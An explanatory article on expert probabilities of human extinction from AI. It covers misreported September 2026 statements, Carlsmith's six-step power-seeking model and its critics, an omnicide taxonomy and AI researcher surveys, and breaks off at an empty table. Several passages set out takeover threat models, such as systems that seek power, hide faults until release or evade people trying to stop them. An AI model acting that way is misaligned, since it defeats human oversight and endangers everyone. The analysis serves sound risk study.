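# Expert estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI, and how to decide when the odds are uncertain

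## What does a probability of human extinction from AI state?

Researchers, company executives and forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) ends humanity. Such an estimate is usually called p(doom), which is a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Published values range from almost 0 to almost 1, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they answer different questions under the same name. Anyone who wants to use one of these numbers therefore has to establish first which question the speaker was answering.

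### The statements of September 2026

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, two rival developers of the most capable AI systems, working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a language model). On Tuesday 8 September 2026 he resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He wrote that the people who build AI earnestly believe that it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that evening that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "(or similarly bad outcomes)" could come in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) carried all three posts the next morning. Coxon's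 post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

A complete estimate includes an event, a period, any conditions, and the name of the person who holds it. In Hubinger's post, the event is that AI kills all humans, which excludes futures where people survive but machines are in charge. The period is ten years, ending around September 2036. The estimate is his own and has no conditions, so it covers every way the decade might go, including those where governments step in or his own field succeeds. He gives only a lower bound, ">10%", which would fit both 11% and 60%.

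In a follow-up quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, Hubinger added that current models pose "low" risk. He worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Naming this route to extinction doesn't make the 10% conditional on anything.

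Coxon gave no probability in his post. He used the word "could" to report what other people believe, and the period he described was shorter, because the decade ends in 2030 at the latest. Marks also gave no probability, and he described a broader event.

Much of the press conflated these statements, largely because Coxon and Hubinger had used the word "decade" in two senses. Axios opened its report with a warning from all three that AI could destroy humans "this decade". The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* credits "researchers" with an estimate of more than 10% "this decade", though the reporter later names Hubinger and gives his timeframe as ten years. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger correctly but a few lines later restated his figure as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

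Some news coverage also misstated whose estimate it was. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gets both the date and the speaker wrong, though the bullet points below it get both right. HotHardware's *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036* attaches Hubinger's end date to the man who resigned. On PBS, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar rendered Hubinger's message as "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance", which makes one employee's belief sound like the company's. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that Anthropic has not officially assigned any such probability. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Hubinger in full.

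Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, kept Hubinger's ten-year period but reported the minimum as a flat 10% and added a condition, "without proper safeguards", that isn't in Hubinger's sentence. The condition changes what the 10% means. For example, if proper safeguards are as likely as not and would cut the risk to 1%, an overall risk of 10% implies a 19% risk without safeguards, whereas a 10% risk without safeguards implies an overall risk of only 5.5%.

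Slips like these also change what critics argue against. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) tried to refute extinction by 2030. Even if he is right, Hubinger's estimate could still be correct, because more than half of the ten years it covers fall after 2030.

### What kind of probability this is

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event finds it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes a percentage from a lab's alignment lead to be an expert estimate backed by a track record.

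Credences must follow the rules of probability, so readers can find some errors in published estimates without waiting to see what happens. A person's credence that an event will happen and their credence that it won't must add up to 1. An event also can't be less probable than another event it includes. Existential catastrophe includes extinction, so it must be at least as likely, and extinction by 2100 must be at least as likely as extinction by 2036. If someone's published numbers break these rules, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

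Whether probabilities are consistent with each other is a separate question from whether they match what happens. Forecasters are well calibrated when, for example, the events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration is therefore a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single one. A weather forecaster makes enough forecasts to check within months, but human extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

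People still want a number because they use it to make decisions. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance that eight billion people die is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and a 1% chance is an expected loss of 80 million. Because the expected loss is proportional to the probability, it matters a great deal exactly which event the 10% refers to.

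### Which event

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The last is often called disempowerment, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control over its future.

Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the probability depends on the outcome chosen. Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, published them in April 2023 in a short post, *My views on "doom"*. He gave about a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI, an outcome that later summaries of the post shorten to extinction. He also gave about 20% to an AI takeover, and nearly 50% to the broadest outcome, that humanity has "somehow irreversibly messed up our future" within ten years of building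 powerful AI.

The first two outcomes overlap, because a takeover might kill most people, so adding them would count those futures twice. The third includes both, along with futures in which people survive and stay in control but permanently ruin their prospects. Headlines and lists mostly quoted the 50% figure, and quoted it accurately, but a reader who took it as Christiano's chance of mass death would have overestimated that chance by a factor of about two and a half.

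The gap can be wider. The economist Noah Smith, interviewed by Liron Shapira for the show *Doom Debates*, had earlier put total extinction at 0.1%. Asked again some months later, he said that the collapse of civilisation might have been at "one percent or something" on the same view of the world. So one man, with one set of beliefs about AI, had a p(doom) of 0.1% or of 1%. (He has since raised it.)

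Some estimates that look like probabilities of extinction are for even less severe outcomes. Scribner's article includes a chart from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland with experts' estimates of the probability of "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030. The highest is 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, but a catastrophe in that sense can leave nearly everyone alive.

### Which period

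A probability without a period is close to meaningless for an event that could happen in any year. The conversion is simple if one assumes that the risk is the same every year. Take Hubinger's floor of 10% in ten years, and call the yearly risk *q*. Humanity survives the ten years with probability (1 − *q*)^10, which has to equal 0.9. So

*q* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05% a year. From 2026 to 2100 is 74 years, and the chance that the catastrophe happens somewhere in that time is 1 − 0.9^7.4, about 54%. The same belief about yearly risk is therefore a p(doom) of 10% for someone who looks ten years ahead and of 54% for someone who looks to the end of the century.

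The arithmetic also shows how large the "by 2030" error is. At a constant rate, a 10% risk over ten years is only about 4% over the first four. A 10% risk over four years means a yearly risk of about 2.6% and a ten-year risk of 23%, so the journalists who moved the date more than doubled Hubinger's estimate, even though they repeated his number exactly. The period also matters when comparing estimates. AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%, but that was over a hundred years and included similarly severe disempowerment as well as extinction, so it is much further below Hubinger's figure than comparing 5% with 10% suggests.

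Few people who give these numbers believe the rate is constant. Hubinger says that current models pose low risk and that he fears a later kind of system, which implies that the risk rises as such systems get closer. It might then fall if humanity learns to control them. A hypothetical forecaster might put doom at 5% by 2040 and 50% by 2100. Counting from 2026, that is about 0.4% a year until 2040 and nearly three times as much, about 1.1% a year, afterwards. Extending the 5% estimate at a constant rate would give only about 24% by 2100. The 54% above therefore illustrates how a probability changes with the length of the period, and isn't Hubinger's estimate for the century.

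Some estimates cover a period that starts with an event rather than on a fixed date. Christiano's ten years begin when people build powerful AI, so comparing them with Hubinger's ten years requires an estimate of when that will happen.

### Under which conditions

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another occurs. It equals the probability that both occur divided by the probability of the assumed event. Many people who state a p(doom) assume, often without saying so, that somebody builds superintelligence, or at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can.

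Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 50% chance that it would end humanity if built. The probability of extinction by that route is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the researcher also gives AI short of superintelligence a 2% chance of ending humanity in the other 40% of futures, that adds 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, for a total of 30.8%. The researcher can truthfully answer "50%" when asked about the risk if superintelligence is built, and "about 30%" when asked about the overall risk. Someone else who agrees on the 50% but thinks superintelligence is only 10% likely this century would put the overall risk near 5%.

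Conditional statements are sometimes more informative because they show where a person thinks the danger lies. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board the week Coxon resigned, wrote in a passage quoted by Axios, "I expect we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence if people build it before they have made alignment more robust. He added that most people could die after such a loss. The loss of control therefore depends on two conditions, and the deaths depend on the loss of control. "I expect" implies a probability above 50% for the loss of control if both conditions are met, but "could" gives no particular probability for the deaths that might follow. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano also sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, this time without those conditions.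 These statements don't give a p(doom) comparable to his 2023 figures, so they don't show whether his 50% has gone up or down.

Forecasters are especially likely to leave out what they assume about the human response. They may assume that companies and governments will carry on as they do now, or they may allow for the chance that a scare makes them stop. The pseudonymous founder of the website 15.ai wrote on 10 September 2026 that his probability of humans being extinct by 2100 because of AI was below 1%, since he expected humanity always to find ways to intervene. He stated the event, the date and the assumption about human behaviour in a single sentence, which makes his estimate more clearly specified than most from better-known people.

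### Tables of famous names

Several websites keep tables that list public figures and each person's p(doom). Newspapers copy from these tables, and readers mistake them for polls. The rows below are typical, but they also include the event and conditions that the tables leave out, as far as the published notes give them.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (2026) | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years from September 2026 |
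| Paul Christiano, former OpenAI alignment lead (2023) | about 50% | humanity irreversibly spoils its future | within ten years of building powerful AI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate in physics (2024) | 10–20%, or over 50% | extinction, in most press reports | none listed; the lower range allows for other people's views |
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner (2023) | 20% | it "turns out catastrophic" | none listed |
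| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none listed |
| Holden Karnofsky, former head of the funder Open Philanthropy (2022) | 10–90% | AI takeover | if transformative AI arrives very soon |
| Yann LeCun, former chief AI scientist at Meta (2024) | under 0.01% | less likely than an asteroid wiping humanity out | none listed |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% or more | "doom" | a hundred years |

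These people mostly answered different questions. Karnofsky wrote that, for the scenario he was discussing, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of a takeover under 10% or over 90%, and the compilers recorded this range of views he considered reasonable as his own p(doom). Hinton gave two ranges. The higher is his independent impression, based on his own reading of the evidence, and the lower is his all-things-considered estimate, which allows for the fact that other informed people disagree with him. Tables with room for only one number usually drop the higher. Compilers have written ">0%" for Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, since neither gave a number.

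Secondary sources can also misdate estimates. One widely read table lists 2025 as the date of a 5–50% range that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave in a written interview in 2011.

Differences in definition explain only some of the disagreement. Changing the event, period or condition moved the probabilities in the worked examples above by a factor of roughly two to ten. A gap between 10% and 50% is well within that range, so two people with those numbers may hold the same view. But no plausible choice of definition could turn a single belief into both LeCun's estimate of under 0.01% and Yampolskiy's of over 99.9%, so they must disagree about AI itself. The tables show that such extremes exist, but they are close to useless for ranking everyone in between.

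### The name and its critics

The earliest known use of the shorthand is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI. For more than a decade, it was used mostly by that forum's readers and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and after Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, began to warn publicly of the dangers. In December of that year, Kevin Roose introduced it to readers of the *New York Times* as a grim new metric in Silicon Valley.

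Isaac King asked people to stop using the term a few weeks later, in a LessWrong post titled *Stop talking about p(doom)* (January 2024). He objected that it doesn't specify what counts as doom, what period the estimate covers, or whether the speaker assumes that AGI gets built, so two people can exchange numbers without learning where they differ. The examples above support his objection. Speakers can supply the missing details, as Christiano did, but he needed a whole post to do it. People like the term because it fits into a conversation, so they will usually leave the details out.

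King and other critics have also suggested that having a p(doom) signals membership of a group that takes the risks of AI seriously. They are probably partly right, since stating a figure that no event will test in time carries little risk, and in some circles having none would look odd. Such a signal can still be sincere. Signalling is also a weaker explanation of what Hubinger did, because he was addressing a large audience outside the group and claimed that his own employer lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence.

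The signalling account does explain why people outside the group received the number so differently. Inside a lab, as Axios put it, a 10% p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent. People outside compared it with the risk they would accept from an aircraft or a drug. In an interview that Scribner quotes, Hinton calls such figures a wild guess, though he continues to give a figure.

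### What a usable report of an estimate contains

Someone who passes on a p(doom) should state:

- the event in the speaker's own terms, and whether it is extinction, disempowerment or something less
- the period, with a calendar year for its end, or the event that starts the clock
- any condition, such as that somebody builds superintelligence or that safeguards stay as they are, and "none stated" where there is none
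- whose belief it is, when they expressed it, and whether it already allows for the views of others
- whether the number is a single value, a range or a floor.

The September argument began when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on 8 September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans by about September 2036 at more than 10%. He did not make the estimate depend on any condition or give an upper limit, and he was not speaking for the company. He considers the risk from current models low, but is concerned about superintelligence that may come from AI systems improving themselves.

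## How does one person arrive at such a number?

Evan Hubinger gave his 10% without explaining in the same sentence how he reached it, and most of the figures in the tables also come without an explanation. Geoffrey Hinton recently told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, agrees with the second remark and asks what a sensible estimate would look like. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* suggests that people in the labs may be putting probabilities on things they have no way to assess.

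A few people have shown how they got their numbers. Some multiplied the chances of the steps that lead to catastrophe, and others compared AI with earlier cases. A person can also list the ways catastrophe could happen, or start from what better-informed people believe.

### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that take power nobody meant them to have, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy. He argued that money, computers and influence help with almost any goal, so a capable system with slightly wrong goals has a reason to acquire them and to get round anyone who tries to stop it. He limited the argument to what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (scientific research,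 business strategy, persuasion), make and carry out plans, and accurately represent what power over people would let them do.

His estimate covers more than extinction, because people might survive but lose power. It leaves out harm done by humans using AI, which most people's p(doom) includes.

| Step, assuming the steps above it | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
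| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

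The first figure is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. The report doesn't defend it, and he invited readers to substitute their own. The remaining 20% at the second step is mostly the chance that the world will rely on collections of specialised systems, none of which plans in the relevant sense. He found the third step hard to judge. Developers who train a system to behave well don't directly control or understand its goals, but testing should expose many faults before release, and a system that hides its faults until release is a fairly special case.

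At the fourth step, he expected smaller accidents to come first and alarm people, but doubted that every company and government would respond well. At the fifth, he pointed out that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He admitted that he hadn't thought much about the sixth.

Every probability after the first is conditional on the earlier steps, so the six can be multiplied. Carlsmith reported the product as about 5%, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six steps.

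Moderate changes to the factors can combine into a large change in the total. Raising one of the 40% steps to 55% only takes the total from 5.1% to 7.1%. But if someone accepts the whole structure and puts each of the first five probabilities fifteen points higher, the total rises to 17%. If they put each fifteen points lower, it falls to 1%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own, he got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

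In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He gave only the new total and did not revise the six factors. One way to get near it is to treat the first two factors as certain and keep the other four, which gives 9.9%. A reader who now thinks it obvious that companies can and will build such systems should therefore not quote the original 5% as the argument's result.

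### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for what can go wrong in a calculation like this. One part of his complaint concerns steps that tend to happen together. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and disaster requires four steps. Each step has a 90% chance in the hard case and a 10% chance in the easy case. Considered alone, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying 50% four times gives about 6%. The correct probability of disaster is about 33%, which is half of 0.9^4 plus a tiny amount from the easy case. It is higher because, if the first three steps have happened, that is strong evidence that AI is hard to control, so the fourth has about a 90% chance.

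Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so in principle he has allowed for this. Whether he allowed enough depends on how well he imagined a world in which everything before each step had gone wrong, and he acknowledges that doing so is difficult.

The number of steps also affects the result. People are reluctant to say 98% or 99% about anything uncertain, so every extra step tends to lower the total. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%. Someone who wants a conclusion to look unlikely can split it into many steps and rely on the audience to be cautious about each one. There is no natural number of steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument with differently worded claims, including one on whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

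A chain of steps also leaves out any catastrophe that could happen without one of those steps. Carlsmith acknowledges this and says his total is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system might seek power without meeting his definition of APS.

Carlsmith's main reply is that a shorter argument has the same problem in a less visible form. If catastrophe requires several things to go wrong, a person who guesses the total directly still has to account for all of them, and may forget to. A bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. This seems right, and is a reason to do the calculation more than one way. Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, though,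 because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions, and he said himself that it did little to prevent bias.

The three-step version is more useful for comparing people's estimates. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. (Nate Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky.) His total is about seventeen times Carlsmith's. He is more confident that APS systems will arrive by 2070, which contributes a factor of 1.3, and he thinks they will be harder to make safe, which contributes 2.7. The largest factor, 4.8, comes from the last step, his higher probability that misaligned systems would disempower humanity once deployed.

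Soares and Carlsmith disagree mostly about what happens after release. Soares expects that a system capable of long and deep reasoning could invent something like lethal nanomachines and use them before anyone could react. Carlsmith replied in the same exchange that nanotechnology and biotechnology seemed uniquely frightening, and that scenarios were harder to construct without them. The number of steps can't explain the gap between their estimates, because both used three. But Soares thought even his 77% was a bit low, partly because he hadn't corrected his quick figures for the multiple-stage fallacy.

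Soares would also start from what survival requires. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that in Carlsmith's model all the conditions have to hold for catastrophe, while in Soares's any one of several is enough. If survival takes four separate successes, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving and the risk is 59%. Multiplying the steps to disaster tends to give a lower estimate of the risk than multiplying the steps to safety, even if both people are equally cautious at each step. Carlsmith's appendix includes versions that estimate the chance of safety, but they use the same steps with the probabilities reversed, so they had to come out at 95% safe.

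The method also doesn't stop a person from starting with a total that feels right and adjusting the six rough estimates until they produce it. In the forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one commenter worried that effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with money and work) had a record of understating AI risk in their public writing. That accusation is hard to test, and the same suspicion would apply equally to someone who favors high numbers.

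A short chain of estimates can leave out a step. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio said his 20% rested on several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade and a greater than 50% likelihood that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so reaching 20% requires one or more further factors that together come to less than 80%, perhaps for the chance that such an attack succeeds. Bengio's second step also includes human misuse, which Carlsmith left out, so his total and Carlsmith's don't measure the same risk.

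### Comparing AI with earlier cases

A person who distrusts chains can ask how often similar events have happened. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases enough like the new one to be worth counting.

One possible comparison is with what happens to a species when a more intelligent one appears. Humans now control the fate of chimpanzees, and on this view the cause is a difference in intelligence rather than strength. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but notes that chimpanzees have never controlled the fate of mice, despite being much more intelligent. He thinks it matters more that humans will control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

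Past technologies look more reassuring because they suggest that societies notice danger and pull back. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, fewer states have nuclear weapons than Carlsmith thinks he would have predicted in 1950, and people have largely left human cloning alone. However, these hazards are passive. Radioactive contamination, for example, doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. The worry about power-seeking AI is that it would work against the people trying to control it, and these cases lack that feature.

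Other people look at how past predictions of doom turned out. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, describes growing up practising for nuclear war under a school desk, then living through warnings of nuclear winter and climate catastrophe, and is a little sceptical of the warnings about AI. That experience is a good reason to distrust confident dates. It is weaker evidence on extinction itself, because living people can only have seen predictions of human extinction fail, however high the risk was.

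The history of AI offers a more specific class. *How Much Should You Freak out About AI?* argues for being less alarmed than Yudkowsky, partly because AI researchers have long exaggerated. Its first example is from 1958, when Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Because the predicted event did eventually happen, this class gives more support to the view that AI researchers' predictions come true late than to the view that they never come true.

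In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) compares building AI that keeps improving itself without human help to making self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have tried to make such life for about seventy years, and they have produced many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. Klainerman thinks self-improving AI is an even more ambitious goal, and he calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. His analogy applies only to catastrophes that depend on runaway self-improvement. Carlsmith's argument puts little weight on it, and a person who wanted to use AI to make a pathogen wouldn't need it.

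The estimate depends heavily on which past cases AI is compared to. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, says that if something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the chance that it happens in the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). I made up the counts in the following examples for illustration. If AI is compared to fifty major technologies, none of which ended humanity, the estimate is 1/52, or about 2%. If it is compared to four famous warnings of extinction, all wrong so far, the estimate is 1/6, or 17%. If it is compared to five meetings between a species and a more capable rival, in four of which the weaker one lost out, the estimate is 5/7, or 71%. None of the three results uses any evidence about AI beyond the decision about what AI resembles.

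Carlsmith used a much looser reference class. His scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought that such detailed visions generally turn out wrong, so he lowered his probabilities by some amount that he couldn't specify. Most people estimating this risk probably use reference classes in the same way, as a reason to slightly adjust an estimate they reached by another method.

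### Listing the ways it could happen

Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* for the many people who respond to a claim about extinction by asking how it would happen. Omnicide means the killing of all or almost all humans. They call it unintentional if nobody intended to kill. If somebody did, they sort it by whether the intention was held by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. An attack meant for only part of the population counts as intentional omnicide if it ends up killing almost everyone.

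Each of the five categories has its own story. In the unintentional one, robots become the main producers and consumers, solar panels replace farmland because supplying machines pays better than growing crops, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments program their drone fleets to retaliate when a rival crosses a line, and each retaliation triggers another. In the third story, a robotics company at war with governments vaccinates its own staff and then releases a pathogen. In the fourth, a small group uses a simulated world to rehearse killing everyone until the plan works. In the last, an AI that runs a social network obtains the code of a more general system, and the two systems take over and later have no further use for people.

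The five categories cover every possible omnicide, and each case goes in the first category it fits, so the categories don't overlap. Their probabilities can therefore be added, so someone who gives 2% to each has a total of 10%. Critch and Tsimerman don't give any probabilities. Critch had put his own p(doom) at 85% in a 2024 interview, but the list provides no evidence for or against that number.

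Adding the probabilities of different pathways gives too high a total when the pathways overlap, as they do in most lists. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) includes misaligned AI, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment among its pathways, and stresses that they interact. A company that rushes because of a competitor is more likely to release a misaligned system and to neglect its safeguards against misuse. Four such pathways at 5% each might have a combined probability of nearly 20% if they seldom occur together, or only 5% if they always do.

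Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because more things have to be true, but usually makes it more convincing. A reader who finds the drone war far-fetched has learned little about the probability of omnicide by states, which includes every other way that states might do it. A list also doesn't help much with routes that nobody has thought of. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith called "things we can't think of right now" plausibly the biggest source of danger by far. The paper also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, and futures in which people survive without power are outside its subject.

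A list can still correct an estimate of zero. Someone who gave extinction no chance because they couldn't see how it would happen no longer has that reason after reading five ways it could. The columnist at The American Conservative went through something like this when he asked an AI system how AI could cause human extinction and found a few of its answers "scarily plausible". Lists also show what expertise the question needs. Critch and Tsimerman's stories involve epidemics, food production and military command, and one of Gary Marcus's objections, which Talking Points Memo endorses, is that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields it would come from.

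### Starting from what others believe

Hinton's independent impression is above 50%, but he lowers his estimate to 10–20% to allow for other people's views. That is a lot of deference for someone who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. If those other people average 5%, a simple weighted average comes to 15% when his own 50% gets a weight of about 22% and their estimate gets 78%. These weights are a reconstruction, as Hinton gave only the two ranges.

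Averaging like this is sound when people have seen much the same evidence and each judges it with some error. The errors partly cancel, and nobody has a special reason to trust their own estimate. When people know different things, the average can stay too close to where they started. Suppose two researchers both start at 10%, and each moves to 30% after learning something the other doesn't know. Their average is 30%, but a third person who learned both things should be well above that. In odds, which are *p* divided by (1 − *p*), each researcher moved from 1/9 to 3/7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying that factor twice gives odds of about 1.65, or 62%, if the two discoveries are separate evidence.

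The opposite mistake is to count one piece of thinking several times. Suppose two people out of ten have studied the question and reached 50% and 2%, and the other eight have copied the 50%. The average of all ten is 45%, but the average of the two who studied the question is 26%. A newspaper would similarly count the sceptics twice if it averaged their estimates with Hinton's 10–20%, because he had already allowed for their views. People should contribute their independent impressions to a group average, but use estimates that take everyone else's views into account when making a decision. The tables mix these two kinds of estimate without labelling them.

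A person's estimate also depends on whom they defer to. Carlsmith wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being concerned about it, and that he was too. He tried to correct for this but doubted that he had succeeded. The writer at Talking Points Memo, an outsider, made the same observation more harshly about current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who compare their percentages. Many of these people have read each other for years, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten strangers.

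Most people start without an independent impression of the odds. Oliver (2026), in *If AI could destroy us, why aren’t we screaming?*, says that he is no expert, that very serious people insist the danger is real, and asks what choice he has but to believe them. He had heard figures of 10% and one in four. When a layman defers like this, his estimate depends on which experts were in the news that month, and in September 2026 those were mostly the worried ones. After *Will AI end everything?*, an Oakland talk on making one's own guess, the speaker reported that listeners most often thanked her for the feeling that they could think about the question without deferring.

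The mathematician Timothy Gowers tried to arrive at such a number in public. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) describes how he joined the advisory panel of an AI safety institute that Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy, was setting up. Gowers wasn't an expert and was less worried than Tsimerman, but he didn't know how worried he ought to be and decided to find out. He deferred to other people on whether the question deserved his time, but used his own judgement to answer it.

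He admits that he had avoided reading about the subject. If he had come to believe in a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he would have had to ask himself whether he could face his small grandson without doing something about it. That reason has nothing to do with the evidence, and people who avoid reading because of it keep whatever estimate they started with. Others presumably avoid the sceptics' arguments because they have built a career on the danger.

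Gowers sees the debate as layers. The bottom layer holds the objections that occur to anyone immediately, the next holds the standard answers, then come the replies to those, and so on. When he spent three hours with Yudkowsky in January 2025, for a recording that never appeared, his main objection was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now places the arguments he made then in the bottom layer. Sienicki and Sienicki give a standard answer in their abstract, where they argue that catastrophe doesn't require consciousness, hostility or any intention to harm. Carlsmith's definition also requires only that a system make and carry out plans towards an objective, whether or not it feels anything.

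Gowers has since read Soares and Yudkowsky's book within 24 hours and found it better than he expected. He takes the risk more seriously than he did, but says he is "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position. He also says he finds it hard to separate his own thoughts from what he has read, and that many people have probably had even his own thoughts before. If he ever estimates the risk, compilers of expert estimates will list his number as a separate entry from a Fields medallist, even though it will partly repeat Soares and Yudkowsky's views.

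## What do AI researchers answer when they are surveyed?

Surveys can reach researchers who have never written about extinction, while tables of famous estimates include only people who chose to publish a number. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known series, with surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. In 2023, the median answer (the middle one when all are ranked) was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. In the 2024 survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, the median was 10%.

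### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

AI Impacts chooses whom to survey based on what they have published, not on their expertise in risk. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which added three more conferences and a journal. The team wrote to about 20,000 people, every author whose contact details they could find, and 2,778 took part, compared with 738 in 2022.

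The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients also got advance notice, an offer of payment (about $50) and many reminders. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the team does this so that people with no special interest in extinction will answer too. Before the launch, the team had test respondents think aloud as they took the survey, to find out how they understood each question.

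No respondent sees every question. To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, the team gives most questions to a random subset of respondents. When a question has several wordings, the team also randomly assigns who sees which one. The groups should therefore hold similar views, so a large difference between their answers has to come from the wording.

Almost all respondents (95%) answered one of the three versions of the question. Only about a quarter answered the version about extinction within a hundred years, because the others saw a different one. This has confused some critics, since it looks as if most people skipped the question.

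### Three questions about extinction

Each of the three versions begins "What probability do you put on" and then names a cause of the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Period | Who saw it in 2023 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
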